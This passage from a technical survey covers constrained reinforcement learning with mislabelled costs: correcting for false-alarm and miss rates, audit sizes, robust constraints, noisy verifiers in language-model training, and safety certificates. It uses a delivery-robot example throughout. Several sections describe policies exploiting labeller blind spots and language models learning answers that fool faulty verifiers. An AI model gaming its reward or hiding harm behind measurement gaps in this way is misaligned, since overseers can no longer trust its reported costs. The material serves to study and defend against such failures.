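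*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports less encouraging results. Under 50% label noise, none of five newer training algorithms did better than GRPO. On difficult competition problems, models trained on noisy data showed signs of collapse after 400 steps, while the model trained on clean data kept improving.

### Errors that the tests leave out

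None of these experiments flips event labels that feed directly into an ordinary dual update. TraCeS first passes the labels through an estimator, and the reward experiments have no multiplier. The effective-budget formula is simple algebra, but these experiments do not show how closely a trained policy would match it.

Most of the tests also use equal rates of false alarms and missed hazards. *OSIL* instead adds false alarms, by putting episodes without high costs in the set that people supposedly rejected, and reports that its method is robust to them. None of these studies tests a constraint with missed hazards alone, the error that lets a policy exceed its budget while the logged costs stay within it.

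Independent flips are probably also easier to tolerate than systematic errors. A camera with a blind spot fails in the same place every time, and a policy can learn to go there. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model returned to a problem, so a verdict that was wrong on one visit could be right on the next. TraCeS reuses its labelled episodes, so its errors persist, but they still do not cluster in particular places or actions.

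Moderate effects of label error are hard to detect with only a few runs, because results can vary even when the labels are correct. *Certified Safety Curation* trained a safety classifier using only the correct labels from a subset of episodes, and found that which of the 15 tasks ended up safe depended on which episodes happened to be labeled.

Simulated labellers are the other major limitation, because researchers choose their error rates instead of measuring them. One exception is a small test by Low and colleagues, in which a simulated runner learned only from human labels, with no task reward. It stayed upright for 150 steps in 20 of 30 test episodes with TraCeS and in 15 of 30 with RLSF. Low and colleagues ran each method three times and did not measure how often the person's labels were wrong.

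## Can known error rates be corrected for?

If the false-alarm rate f and the miss rate m are fixed and the operator knows both, a simple change to either the budget or the labels makes training enforce the intended limit. The operator needs to know f far more precisely than m. The correction can do harm if the rates change as the policy changes.

### Two equivalent corrections

A policy whose true hazard rate equals the budget d has a labelled rate of f + (1 − f − m)d. The operator can therefore use that number as the limit on the labels:

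corrected budget = f + (1 − f − m)d

The labeller with f = 3% and m = 10% cut the delivery robot's effective budget from 5% to 2.3%. The corrected budget is 0.03 + 0.87 × 0.05 = 7.35%. With this limit, the robot again sends 37.5% of its trips through the corridor. It collides on 5% of trips, and the logged collision rate is 7.35%.

The other correction keeps the budget at 5% and replaces each label y:

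corrected label = (y − f)/(1 − f − m)

A label of 0 becomes −0.03/0.87 = −0.034, and a label of 1 becomes 0.97/0.87 = 1.115. Neither is a possible number of collisions, but the corrected labels are right on average. After a real collision, the corrected label averages 0.9 × 1.115 − 0.1 × 0.034 = 1. After a safe trip, it averages 0.03 × 1.115 − 0.97 × 0.034 = 0.

Both corrections lead to the same policy if all episodes have the same length. The multiplier λ settles at 2.5 with corrected labels and at about 2.9 with the corrected budget, because the uncorrected labels still shrink the penalty for each real collision. Both corrections also stop false alarms from making λ diverge. At f = 6% and m = 10%, no policy could meet a labelled limit of 5%, but the quiet route's labelled rate of 7.7% is within the corrected budget of 10.2%.

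If episodes vary in length, only the corrected labels work, because routes of different lengths need different adjustments and a single budget cannot provide them. The sensor that labelled every step recorded 22 collisions per hundred trips on the 400-step quiet route and 20 on the 200-step corridor, which made the quiet route look worse. Subtracting f = 0.05% from every step removes 20 expected false alarms from the quiet route and 10 from the corridor, leaving the true figures of 2 and 10.

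### The price is noise

Correcting the labels removes their bias but increases their variance. A corrected label has variance q(1 − q)/(1 − f − m)², where q is the labelled rate. When the robot's collision rate is at its budget, this variance is 0.090, compared with 0.0475 for correct labels, so the operator needs about 1.9 times as many trips to measure the collision rate equally well. If only 1% of trips end in a collision, the same labeller requires five times as many trips as correct labels would. Moving the budget instead requires just as many trips as correcting the labels, because the uncorrected labels vary less but any excess over the budget is smaller in the same proportion.

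The negative labels also have to stay negative. If a program replaces −0.034 with 0, the average label at the robot's budget is 8.2%, further from the true 5% than the uncorrected 7.35%. Clipping only the batch average adds less bias, but in batches of 20 trips it still raises the average estimate from 5% to about 5.75%. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, in which Wang and colleagues brought this correction into reinforcement learning, suggests reducing the variance by mixing corrected and uncorrected rewards. For a cost, any such mixture brings back part of the bias.

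### From disease screening to fairness constraints

Epidemiologists were using the same formula decades earlier. A screening test for a disease has false positives and false negatives, so the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of how many are ill. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, gave the adjustment. In the notation used here, it is

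estimated p = (q − f)/(1 − f − m)

A software guide from the Bristol Vaccine Centre gives an example in which 12.5% of people test positive, and the test comes back positive for 80% of people with the disease and 5% of healthy people. The estimated prevalence is (0.125 − 0.05)/0.75 = 10%. The guide warns that the formula needs exact error rates, which are very hard to obtain. The formula also gives impossible values when the share of positive tests is below the false-positive rate f or above the detection rate 1 − m. An epidemiologist may reasonably report a negative estimate as zero, but a dual update should keep the negative value, for the same reason that it should not clip labels.

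In machine learning, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) applied the idea to training in *Learning with Noisy Labels*. They showed how to rewrite any loss function so that its average over noisy labels equals the original loss on correct ones. The rewritten loss can be negative even when the original never is, as *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) points out.

Fairness researchers then applied such corrections to constraints. Lamy and colleagues limit the difference in treatment between two groups when some people are recorded in the wrong group. Their method multiplies the permitted difference by 1 − α − β, where α and β are the shares of each recorded group who actually belong to the other. This resembles the corrected budget without the added f, because a constant error cancels when one group's average is subtracted from the other's. The error remains when the constraint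 limits a single average, as a collision budget does.

If the error rates differ between groups, each group needs its own correction. Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, give an example in which one group's labels are all correct and a quarter of the other group's labels are wrong. A classifier trained to find the same share of positive cases in both groups appears to do so, but it actually finds half of the positive cases in the first group and two thirds in the second. They correct both the loss and the constraint using separate error rates for each group.

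The same approach can correct the labels from the robot's blocked camera, which made the dangerous corridor look safer than the long route. In the corridor, the camera misses 60% of collisions and raises no false alarms, so each recorded collision should count as 2.5 collisions (1/0.4). On the long route, it catches every collision but raises false alarms on 6 of every 98 safe trips. Correcting for these errors changes the corridor's labelled collision rate from 4% to 10% and the long route's from 8% to 2%, which are the true rates. This works because the error rates are fixed within each route, even though the errors overall depend on the robot's behaviour. However, the operator has to know which situations need separate error rates and measure them for each one.

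When labels have more than two values, such as several degrees of damage, the correction uses a table of how often the labeller confuses each value with another. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2021) invert such a table in *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* to correct constraints that involve several groups. They suggest estimating the table from a small sample whose true values are known.

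### Corrections for faulty verifiers

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two such corrections for training language models with verifiers that sometimes accept wrong answers or reject right ones. The backward correction computes a corrected reward in the same way as the corrected label and requires both error rates. The forward correction reweights the answers in the policy update and requires only e, the share of right answers that the verifier rejects.

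The operator needs to know only one error rate, e, which is the share of right answers that the verifier rejects. One pair of weights that works is e for an accepted answer and e − 1 for a rejected one. A right answer then has an average weight of (1 − e)e + e(e − 1) = 0. A wrong answer has an average weight of a + e − 1, where a is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. This is negative for any verifier that is better than chance, so the update makes wrong answers less likely and right ones more likely.

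The same reasoning applies to costs, where a false alarm corresponds to rejecting a right answer. It replaces each label y with y − f, which is the corrected label without the division. This is enough for the policy, because a larger λ can make up for a penalty that is too small. But the limit on the average of y − f must be (1 − f − m)d, so enforcing the budget d still requires knowing m.

Cai and colleagues estimate e during training by having a small language model recheck some of the answers a rule-based checker rejects. Gupta and Joshi report that rechecking about 10% of rejections was enough. When the checker wrongly rejected answers in certain formats, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gain over the rule-based reward was only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

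El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that the backward correction has no effect in standard GRPO, because subtracting the group's average reward cancels the −f and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the 1/(1 − f − m). They therefore divide instead by an estimate of the standard deviation that correct rewards would have had. They also use Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the average but does not divide.

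In 16 tests of Dr. GRPO on mathematics problems, correct rewards were flipped at known rates. The correction improved accuracy in every test, by 0.5 to 15.5 percentage points. Later tests used existing reward models as verifiers, with estimated error rates. The first two reward models in the table judged mathematics problems, and the third judged programs.

| Reward model | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Gain for Qwen3-0.6B | Gain for Llama-3.2-1B |
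|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 21.6% | 32.4% | 2.3 points | 4.5 points |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 2.3 points | 6.7 points |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 53% | 23.3% | 1.5 points | 0.1 points |

The individual gains are uncertain. El Mansouri and colleagues also tested standard GRPO with corrected rewards and its usual division, which should give the same results as no correction. But accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one reward model and rose by 0.8 with the other, so differences of a few points can arise from chance or small software details. The 16 improvements in a row are much better evidence that the correction helps than any single gain.

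The correction probably helps for a different reason than it would in a constraint. After Dr. GRPO subtracts the group average, the correction only multiplies the result by 1/(1 − f − m), which is 1.7 for AceMath. This strengthens the reward relative to the penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Weakening that penalty and raising the learning rate would have the same effect. In a constraint, the correction also changes the level that training enforces, which none of these experiments tests.

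Knowing the average error rates also does not help with every kind of error. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, some of the answer keys contained the model's own typical mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed there even with the true error rates, and that only rechecking the answer keys worked. They also found no test of either correction against errors the model can learn to exploit.

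### Why f matters more than m

In practice, the operator has only estimates of f and m. Differentiating the Rogan–Gladen formula shows how errors in them affect the estimated hazard rate:

change per point of error in f = −(1 − p)/(1 − f − m)

change per point of error in m = p/(1 − f − m)

In absolute value, the first is (1 − p)/p times as large as the second, the same ratio as for the effective budget. At p = 1%, this ratio is 99.

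Overestimating f and overestimating m also have opposite effects. An operator who overestimates f subtracts too many false alarms and lets the policy cause too many hazards, while one who overestimates m makes the policy more cautious than necessary. The table shows the results for the robot when the true rates are f = 3% and m = 10% and the intended limit is 5%.

| Assumed f | Assumed m | Corrected budget | True collision rate that training allows |
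|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10% | 7.35% | 5.0% |
| 2% | 10% | 6.40% | 3.9% |
| 4% | 10% | 8.30% | 6.1% |
| 3% | 0% | 7.85% | 5.6% |
| 3% | 20% | 6.85% | 4.4% |

A one-point error in f does more damage than a ten-point error in m. Rad and colleagues advise measuring 1 − f − m early when a verifier supplies the reward, but that value is not enough to set a budget. If the operator overestimates f by one point and underestimates m by one point, 1 − f − m is exactly right, but the robot is allowed 6.1 collisions per hundred trips.

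### How large does the audit have to be?

An audit measures both rates by checking a sample of events with a more reliable method. Suppose hazards occur on 1% of events, f is 0.5% and m is 10%. An error of 0.1 points in f shifts the estimated hazard rate by about 0.11 points, or a tenth of its true value. The number of safe events needed to measure f within 0.1 points, with 95% confidence, is

1.96² × 0.005 × 0.995/0.001² ≈ 19,000

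The auditor needs to check only the flagged events, because only those can be false alarms. The auditor can then estimate the false-alarm rate by dividing the number of false alarms by the approximate number of safe events. That number is close to the total, since almost all events are safe. Among 19,300 random events, the labeller would flag about 270.

Measuring the miss rate m needs less precision but more checking. A random sample of 10,000 events contains about 100 hazards, which is enough to measure a miss rate of 10% within about 6 points. At this hazard rate, an error of 6 points in m shifts the estimated hazard rate by only 0.07 points. But the auditor has to check every unflagged event, more than 9,800 in total, to find the roughly 10 missed hazards.

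An auditor who checks only flagged events cannot estimate m, even by checking all of them. In the earlier example of 1,000 trips, 78 had a recorded collision, and 40 of those collisions were real. If those 40 were the only real collisions, m = 0. If there were 50 real collisions in total, m = 20%, and if there were 400, m = 90%. The flagged trips would look the same in each case, so they determine only the product (1 − m)p, here 4%, and not m and p separately.

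Walter explains in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* that medical researchers have the same problem, because they usually confirm a diagnosis only in people with at least one positive test. A second, different labeller can help. If a bump sensor and a camera miss collisions independently, we can estimate the camera's detection rate as the share of the bump sensor's confirmed collisions that the camera also recorded. But if both tend to miss the same gentle collisions, this estimate is too high.

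Staging hazards is faster than waiting for them to happen. An operator could stage 100 collisions and count how many the camera records, but the measured detection rate is only valid if staged collisions are as easy to detect as real ones. El Mansouri and colleagues did something similar when they changed numbers in correct solutions to make half of their 1,494 test cases wrong.

The calibration by El Mansouri and colleagues was also much less precise than a budget requires. Their bound allows an error of about 11 points in 1 − f − m, which changes only the strength of the training signal when the labels are used as a reward. But an error of that size in f, with a budget of 5%, could more than triple the permitted hazard rate or leave no policy that complies.

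### Setting the multiplier from the audit

An operator who checks 10,000 random events also learns the hazard rate directly, to within about 0.2 percentage points when p = 1%. The correction therefore saves work only if the operator can reuse the measured error rates, f and m, in later rounds of training. Otherwise, the operator can ignore them and use the audited hazard rate in the dual update.

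The cheap labels then train only the policy. In each round, the process would be as follows.

1. The labeller marks every trip, and the cost critic learns from these labels which actions lead to more hazards.
2. An auditor checks a random sample of the same trips, including unflagged ones.
3. The dual update compares the audited collision rate with the original budget of 5%.

A multiplier λ set from measured cost rises to offset a penalty that the labels shrink at a fixed rate, but it cannot help if the labels give a dangerous route the same cost as a safe one.

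The sample in each round can be small if λ moves slowly, since λ adds up the results of many audits. The operator can also get a more precise estimate from the same audit by taking the labelled collision rate across all trips, adding the share of audited trips with a missed collision and subtracting the share with a false alarm. With f = 3%, m = 10% and a collision rate of 5%, this estimate has about 30% less variance than the audited collision rate alone, provided the labelled trips greatly outnumber the audited ones. The estimate is right on average for any pattern of errors, because the audit measures the errors under the current policy.

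### When a correction goes out of date

Auditing once and continuing to use the result can make the true collision rate worse, as it does for the robot with access to the unlit loading bay. Early in training, when only 2% of trips go through the bay, the camera misses about 6% of all collisions and raises no false alarms. The operator lowers the budget from 5% to 4.7% to compensate. The robot meets the stricter limit by using the bay more often, and its true collision rate ends up at 16.6%, compared with 16.25% without the correction.

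Repeating the same audit raises the true collision rate to 20%. After training with the stricter limit, the camera misses 72% of collisions overall, so the corrected budget is 1.4%. No route has a logged rate below 2%, so λ grows without limit. The bay and the quiet route have the same logged rate, so the robot makes every trip through the bay, where it earns more.

Using a separate error rate for each route solves the problem. In the bay, the camera records one collision in ten, so each recorded collision should count as 10. The bay's labelled rate then becomes the correct 20%, and the robot returns to its intended mix of the corridor and the quiet route. However, the corrected labels in the bay have about 12 times the variance of error-free labels. Early random audits are also unlikely to measure the bay's miss rate well, because 1,000 trips include only about 20 through the bay, with four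 collisions. Sending the robot through the bay for 500 trips would produce about 100 collisions.

Even then, the operator has to repeat the audit, because the policy may reach new situations. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. That comparison did not involve reinforcement learning, and they consider it an open question whether verifiers with access to a reference answer deteriorate in the same way during training. They recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training.

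How often to audit depends on how quickly the policy can exploit an error. Gupta and Joshi review tests from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* in which using a perfect verifier at every tenth training step kept some models improving that would otherwise have stalled. Preventing the worst collapses required the perfect verifier at every second step, and even then the models kept producing the answers that fooled the faulty verifier.

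## How can a constraint hold when the label errors are unknown?

An operator who knows the error rates only roughly can still keep true hazards within the budget by planning for the worst case. A robust constraint must hold for every possibility in a stated uncertainty set, which for label errors can contain error rates or whole cost functions. A policy that satisfies this constraint meets the budget if the set contains the true error rates or cost function. Planning for the worst case reduces reward, and a set that is too large may leave no policy that complies.

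### A budget from ranges of f and m

Suppose the delivery robot's operator knows only that the false-alarm rate f is between 1% and 3% and the miss rate m between 10% and 30%. With exact rates, the corrected budget f + (1 − f − m)d can also be written as

f(1 − d) + (1 − m)d

The robust limit is the smallest value of this expression over all the possible rates. The expression rises with f and falls with m, so the smallest value comes from the lowest f and the highest m:

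0.01 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 4.45%

The lowest f is the worst case because more of the logged collisions are then real. With the limit at 4.45%, the true collision rate stays at or below 5% for any error rates in the two ranges, but how far below depends on the actual error rates.

| True f | True m | Highest true collision rate allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 10% | 3.9% |
| 3% | 30% | 2.2% |
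| 3% | 10% | 1.7% |

In the last row, the original robot cannot comply because even its quiet route has 2 collisions per hundred trips, so the multiplier λ would grow without limit. With the safer quiet route, which has 1 collision per hundred trips, the robot can comply. But it sends only 7% of its trips through the corridor instead of the 44% that the true budget permits, and loses 0.074 of reward per trip.

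Most of this loss comes from the uncertainty about f. If the operator knew that f = 3% and m = 10%, the limit would be 7.35%, which is 2.9 points higher. The two-point range of f accounts for 1.9 of those points, and the 20-point range of m accounts for the other 1.0. If the operator learned only that f = 3%, the permitted collision rate would rise from 1.7% to 3.9%. Learning only that m = 10% would raise it to 2.8%.

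If the ranges come from an audit, the guarantee is only as reliable as the audit. For example, two separate 95% confidence intervals are both correct with probability at least 90%.

### When the error rates vary between situations

The 4.45% limit works even when error rates vary, as long as f and m stay within their ranges in every situation. The true collision rate on each route is then at most (q − 0.01)/0.69, where q is the logged rate on that route, and the same inequality holds for the average over all trips. If the labeller missed 30% of collisions in the corridor and 10% on the original quiet route, with f = 1% on both, the robot would settle at a true rate of 4.6%.

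The ranges have to cover each situation separately, though. In the unlit loading bay, the camera misses 90% of collisions, although an early audit finds an overall miss rate of 6%. An operator who allowed for a 90% miss rate everywhere, with no false alarms, would have to set the limit at 0.5%, which the robot could not meet even on the quiet route. A separate range for dark places avoids this problem, but the operator must first suspect that the camera works badly there.

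The general version of this problem is a constrained Markov decision process with uncertain costs. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, and c(s, a) the cost of doing so. The total cost is

J_C = Σ x(s, a)c(s, a)

If each cost can lie anywhere in its own interval, the worst case puts every cost at the top of its interval, because x is never negative. The robust problem is then an ordinary constrained problem with the highest plausible costs, which a standard Lagrangian algorithm can solve.

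Sometimes the costs are linked, as when the operator knows that the camera has one blind spot but not where it is. The worst case then depends on the policy, because it is the blind spot location where that policy would have the most hidden collisions. For any fixed costs, J_C is linear in x, so the worst-case J_C is a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex. If some policy satisfies the worst-case constraint with slack, there is no duality gap, and the Lagrangian method can reach the best achievable reward.

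Varagapriya (2025), in *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models*, reviews earlier work that reached the same conclusions. The problem becomes a linear programme when each cost is known to lie within an interval, and a convex programme when the costs lie in a more general set. Standard software can solve both, but these exact methods require a list of all states and known probabilities of moving between them.

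### Most robust algorithms address uncertain dynamics

Recent algorithms for robust CMDPs mostly address a different uncertainty, which is how the world responds to actions. A real floor may be more slippery than the simulated one, for example. The constraint then has to hold for every set of transition probabilities P in an uncertainty set 𝒫:

J_C(π, P) ≤ d for every P in 𝒫

These algorithms assume the costs are correct, so a robot trained to cope with any plausible floor would still use the loading bay if the camera recorded too few collisions there.

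Uncertain dynamics are also harder to handle mathematically. In an ordinary CMDP, the visit frequencies x that policies can produce form a convex set, which is why there is no duality gap. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang et al., 2022), which also proposed a cap on the multiplier, constructs a case in which this set is no longer convex, because the worst dynamics differ between policies.

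A duality gap can result, as Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*. In their example, an agent earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends at home, but a constraint requires it to spend some time in a second state, from which it always returns home on the next step. Each attempt to leave home succeeds with an unknown probability between 25% and 75%. The worst case for the reward is 75%, because the agent is then away more often, and the worst case for the constraint is 25%.

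Suppose each step counts half as much as the one before, and the agent needs a discounted total of 0.1 in the second state. (Ma and colleagues required a total of 1, but no policy in their example can exceed 0.22.) Among policies that use the same probabilities whenever the agent is at home, the best one tries to leave 42% of the time and has a worst-case reward of 1.727. The Lagrangian method's theoretical optimum is 1.755, which no policy of this kind can reach. At the optimal multiplier, always trying to leave and never trying are equally good, and anything in between is worse. A Lagrangian algorithm would therefore tend to jump between these two extremes.

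The gap disappears if the agent can make one random choice before each episode. An agent that always tries to leave in 45% of episodes and never tries in the rest satisfies the constraint and earns 1.755. In an ordinary CMDP, a single policy can always match the averages of such a mixture, but with uncertain dynamics it sometimes cannot. Strong duality therefore depends on which policies are allowed. Ma and colleagues mention a 2024 proof of it that uses a different class of policies.

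### What the robust algorithms guarantee

Some of these algorithms keep the multiplier and others avoid it. The 2022 method by Wang and colleagues updates λ with the worst-case cost. They prove that it converges to a policy that small changes no longer improve, and that this policy meets the constraint under all dynamics in the set, though it may not be the best policy that does.

*Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025) also keeps the multiplier. Its algorithm alternates between improving the policy and making the dynamics worse for it. After T rounds, the remaining error is proportional to 1/T if the algorithm calculates costs and rewards exactly. If it estimates them from T samples, the error is proportional to 1/T^(1/3). The analysis uses one worst case for the reward and the penalty combined, and assumes that the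 Slater condition rules out a duality gap. In the example by Ma and colleagues, the Slater condition holds but a gap remains, because the reward and the constraint have separate worst cases.

Ma and colleagues' algorithm uses no Lagrange multiplier. If the worst-case cost exceeds the budget by more than a set tolerance, the algorithm changes the policy only to reduce that cost. Otherwise it changes the policy to increase the reward, and it keeps the best compliant policy found so far. The lost reward and the constraint violation are each guaranteed to be at most on the order of 1/√T + c, where c is the largest difference between any two sets of dynamics the algorithm considers. Ma and colleagues added c after a discussion on the review site OpenReview revealed an error in the proof. Longer training shrinks the 1/√T term but not c, so the guarantee is weak when the dynamics are very uncertain.

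Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, can guarantee full compliance. They treat the task itself as a cost to minimise and make the larger of two numbers as small as possible:

max(task cost/K, worst-case hazard cost − d)

The constant K is large, so the hazard term dominates whenever the policy is clearly over budget. If the operator knows the best policy's slack ξ, the algorithm finds a compliant policy within ε of the best reward after a number of rounds proportional to 1/(ξ²ε²). Without that knowledge, the policy may exceed the budget by ε, and the number of rounds grows as 1/ε⁴. On four small test problems, the algorithm took 49 to 177 seconds. An earlier method, which has to search for the best achievable reward, took 290 to 620 seconds at its slowest setting.

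These algorithms are unnecessary if only the costs are uncertain and each has its own interval. An operator who is also unsure about the dynamics can give the algorithms the highest plausible costs, because raising a cost never lowers the total under any dynamics.

### A Lagrangian constraint with mislabelled groups

The closest worked example of a Lagrangian constraint with wrong labels comes from fairness research. In *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers that had to treat several groups similarly, using data that recorded some people in the wrong group. A typical constraint requires the classifier to find nearly as large a share of the positive cases in each group as it does overall.

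A classifier that satisfies a fairness constraint for the recorded groups can still violate it for the true groups. The violation for a true group is at most γ, the total variation distance between the true group and the recorded one. This distance ranges from 0 for groups with identical make-up to 1 for groups with nothing in common. If both groups are the same size, γ is at most the share of the true group's members who are recorded in another group. If 10% are misrecorded, the classifier could therefore violate the constraint for the true group by up to 10 percentage points.

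A similar bound applies to a collision budget, because the true collision rate can exceed the logged rate by at most the share of wrong labels. With f = 3%, m = 10% and a true rate of 5%, 3.35% of labels are wrong. An operator who knew only this total would have to assume that every error was a missed collision and lower the limit to 1.65%, which the false alarms alone would exceed. Separate ranges for f and m are much more useful because they allowed a limit of 4.45%.

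Wang and colleagues propose two robust methods that differ in how much information about the label errors they need. Distributionally robust optimisation uses only γ, and requires the constraint to hold for every group whose make-up is within γ of the recorded one. The soft-assignment method also needs a small sample with both true and recorded groups, from which it estimates how often people recorded in one group belong to another. These rates do not identify which people are in the wrong group, so the method looks for the assignment of people to groups that matches the rates and makes the violation largest. The dual update then uses this worst-case violation instead of the recorded one.

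An idealised version of the soft-assignment algorithm provably comes close to the best solution. But it has to solve a difficult optimisation problem in every round, and it produces a random mixture of classifiers. The practical version replaces the optimisation with a small gradient update and has no such guarantee.

The experiments randomly changed the recorded group of between 10% and 50% of people. One task was to predict from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, with three racial groups. The other was to predict whether Taiwanese credit-card clients would default, with three groups based on education. When classifiers used the recorded groups without correction, violations for the true groups grew as the noise increased, while the constraints on the recorded groups still appeared to hold. Both robust methods met the constraints on the true groups on average at every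 noise level.

Both also made more prediction errors, and this cost grew with the noise. Distributionally robust optimisation generally made more errors than soft assignment. In the census task, knowing the true groups would have made fairness almost free. The error rate was 14.6% with the constraint and 14.5% without it, so nearly all of the lost accuracy came from not knowing who belonged to which group. (A classifier that answers "no" for everyone also satisfies these constraints, much as a parked robot has no collisions.)

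These results are encouraging for cost labels, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers created the errors themselves and gave the robust methods the correct noise level, so the experiments do not show what happens when the assumed range is too narrow. The training data also stayed fixed, whereas a robot that is learning can move to places where the labels are worse.

### Pessimistic cost estimates

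An algorithm can also work out a safety margin from its own data. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, do this for an agent that learns how its environment behaves. Their method, SOOPER, needs a cautious policy that is already known to be safe. Before each action, it adds up three quantities:

- the cost so far in the episode
- the predicted cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy
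- a penalty that is larger where the model of the environment is less certain

If the total reaches the budget, the agent switches to the cautious policy. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, including early in training. The proof assumes that the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable and that the cost signal is correct.

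The same idea could apply to a learned cost model, by raising its cost estimates wherever it has few labels. That would protect against too little data, but not against wrong labels. Suppose the robot has made 100 trips through the loading bay and the camera has recorded 2 collisions. A one-sided 95% confidence bound puts the collision rate at no more than 6.2%. After 10,000 trips and 200 recorded collisions, the bound falls to about 2.2%, although the true rate is still 20%. Training several cost models and using the highest estimate would not help either if they were all trained on labels from the same camera.

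### A held-out test for language models

Statistical certificates have the same limitation when they rely on a learned cost. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) developed such a certificate for language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Their method, a variant of Safe RLHF, has three steps.

1. Set aside some of the prompts for a final test.
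2. Train on the other prompts with a stricter constraint, in which the average cost plus several times the usual statistical margin must stay below a threshold τ.
3. Have the trained model answer the held-out prompts, and calculate an upper confidence bound on its average cost. Accept the model if the bound is at most τ. Otherwise, report that no solution was found.

If δ is 10%, the probability of accepting a model whose expected cost exceeds τ is at most 10%. This holds approximately for large samples, as long as users' prompts resemble the test prompts. The stricter training constraint is not needed for the guarantee, but it makes the model more likely to pass the test.

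In 30 trials with a small model and δ = 10%, every model passed and none exceeded the threshold on a larger set of prompts. This is consistent with the guarantee, since it implies a failure rate below about 10% with 95% confidence. Chittepu and colleagues also ran one trial at each of five thresholds with a larger model. Their method met all five, while Safe RLHF failed the two strictest.

However, this guarantee covers only sampling error. The same cost model scores the training and held-out answers, so the test will miss any type of harm that the model fails to detect. The 30 trials also used the model's scores to judge success.

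A more basic problem is that a threshold of zero does not correspond to any particular amount of harm. Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels that set the zero point in Safe RLHF.

The best evidence that the answers improved is a separate comparison in which GPT-4 judged answers to 100 new prompts. It rated the new method's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 46 prompts and more harmful on 29, with 25 ties. The improvement is modest, and such comparisons cannot show what share of the answers were harmful.

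### Certifying the training data

*Certified Safety Curation* uses labels that the scoring model has never seen, which makes its certificate more informative. The method selects the safest recorded episodes for a policy to imitate. A model trained on comparisons gives each episode a safety score. A labeller then checks 200 random episodes and records whether each one exceeded the cost budget.

The method starts with the 15% of episodes that have the best scores. It uses the checked episodes to test whether more than 25% of this selection is unsafe. If the selection passes, the method tests a larger one, and continues until a selection fails. It then certifies the last selection that passed. The probability of certifying a selection that is more than 25% unsafe is at most 10%, however poor the scores are. If the first selection fails, the method certifies nothing and uses a cautious selection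 instead.

The resulting policies kept their average cost within the budget on 12 of 15 simulated tasks. Imitating only the truly safe episodes also succeeded on 12, but required a label for every episode. The method issued certificates on only four tasks, so most of the successful policies had none. When the researchers redrew the checked episodes 2,000 times for each setting, the rate of false certificates never exceeded 7.8%.

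A certificate can still be unreliable on tasks where certificates are rare. On one navigation task, the method certified a selection in about 5% of draws, and all of those certificates were false. The guarantee limits how often false certificates occur across all draws, not the fraction of issued certificates that are false. The researchers therefore recommend also reporting the estimated chance of certification.

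The certificate also covers only the training data, not the policy. On a swimming task, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, but the policy that imitated them had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. The selection can also be too cautious. On a simulated drone task, imitating the selected episodes reduced the cost to zero but cut the reward from 383 to 42.

Errors in the comparisons do not invalidate the certificate. In experiments, flipping up to 30% of the comparisons made the selections worse but did not push the rate of false certificates above 10%. Errors in the 200 checked labels can invalidate it, because the statistical test assumes those labels are correct. If the labeller misses 20% of unsafe episodes at random and raises no false alarms, a selection certified as at most 25% unsafe could be 31% unsafe. To keep the true rate within 25%, the operator would have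 to test against a 20% limit.

It would be worse if the same error affected both the comparisons and the check. Suppose one person compares the episodes and checks the sample, and overlooks one type of hazard both times. Episodes with that hazard get good scores, so the method tends to select them, and the person then marks them as safe in the check. The noise experiments do not test this case, because they changed the comparisons and left the checked labels correct.

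### Certifying the policy itself

The most direct way to certify a finished policy is to run it and measure its cost. *Certified Safety Curation* also includes this test, using 2,000 new episodes for each trained policy. The upper bound on the expected cost was within the budget for every training run on 10 of the 15 tasks. The test accounts for any mistakes the policy made when it imitated the data, but it requires running a policy that may be unsafe, and the measured costs have to be correct.

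If the labels may be wrong, the operator can combine a statistical test with a range for the error rates. Suppose the robot's budget allows collisions on 5% of trips. If a perfectly accurate inspector finds no collisions in a random sample, the operator needs 59 trips to be 95% confident that the collision rate is within the budget. If the inspector may miss up to 30% of collisions, the rate of recorded collisions has to be below 3.5%, and the operator needs 85 trips without a recorded collision. If the inspector may miss up to 90%, the operator needs 598. In each case, the operator needs a larger sample if some collisions are recorded. If the operator cannot put an upper limit on the miss rate, no number of trips without a recorded collision is enough.
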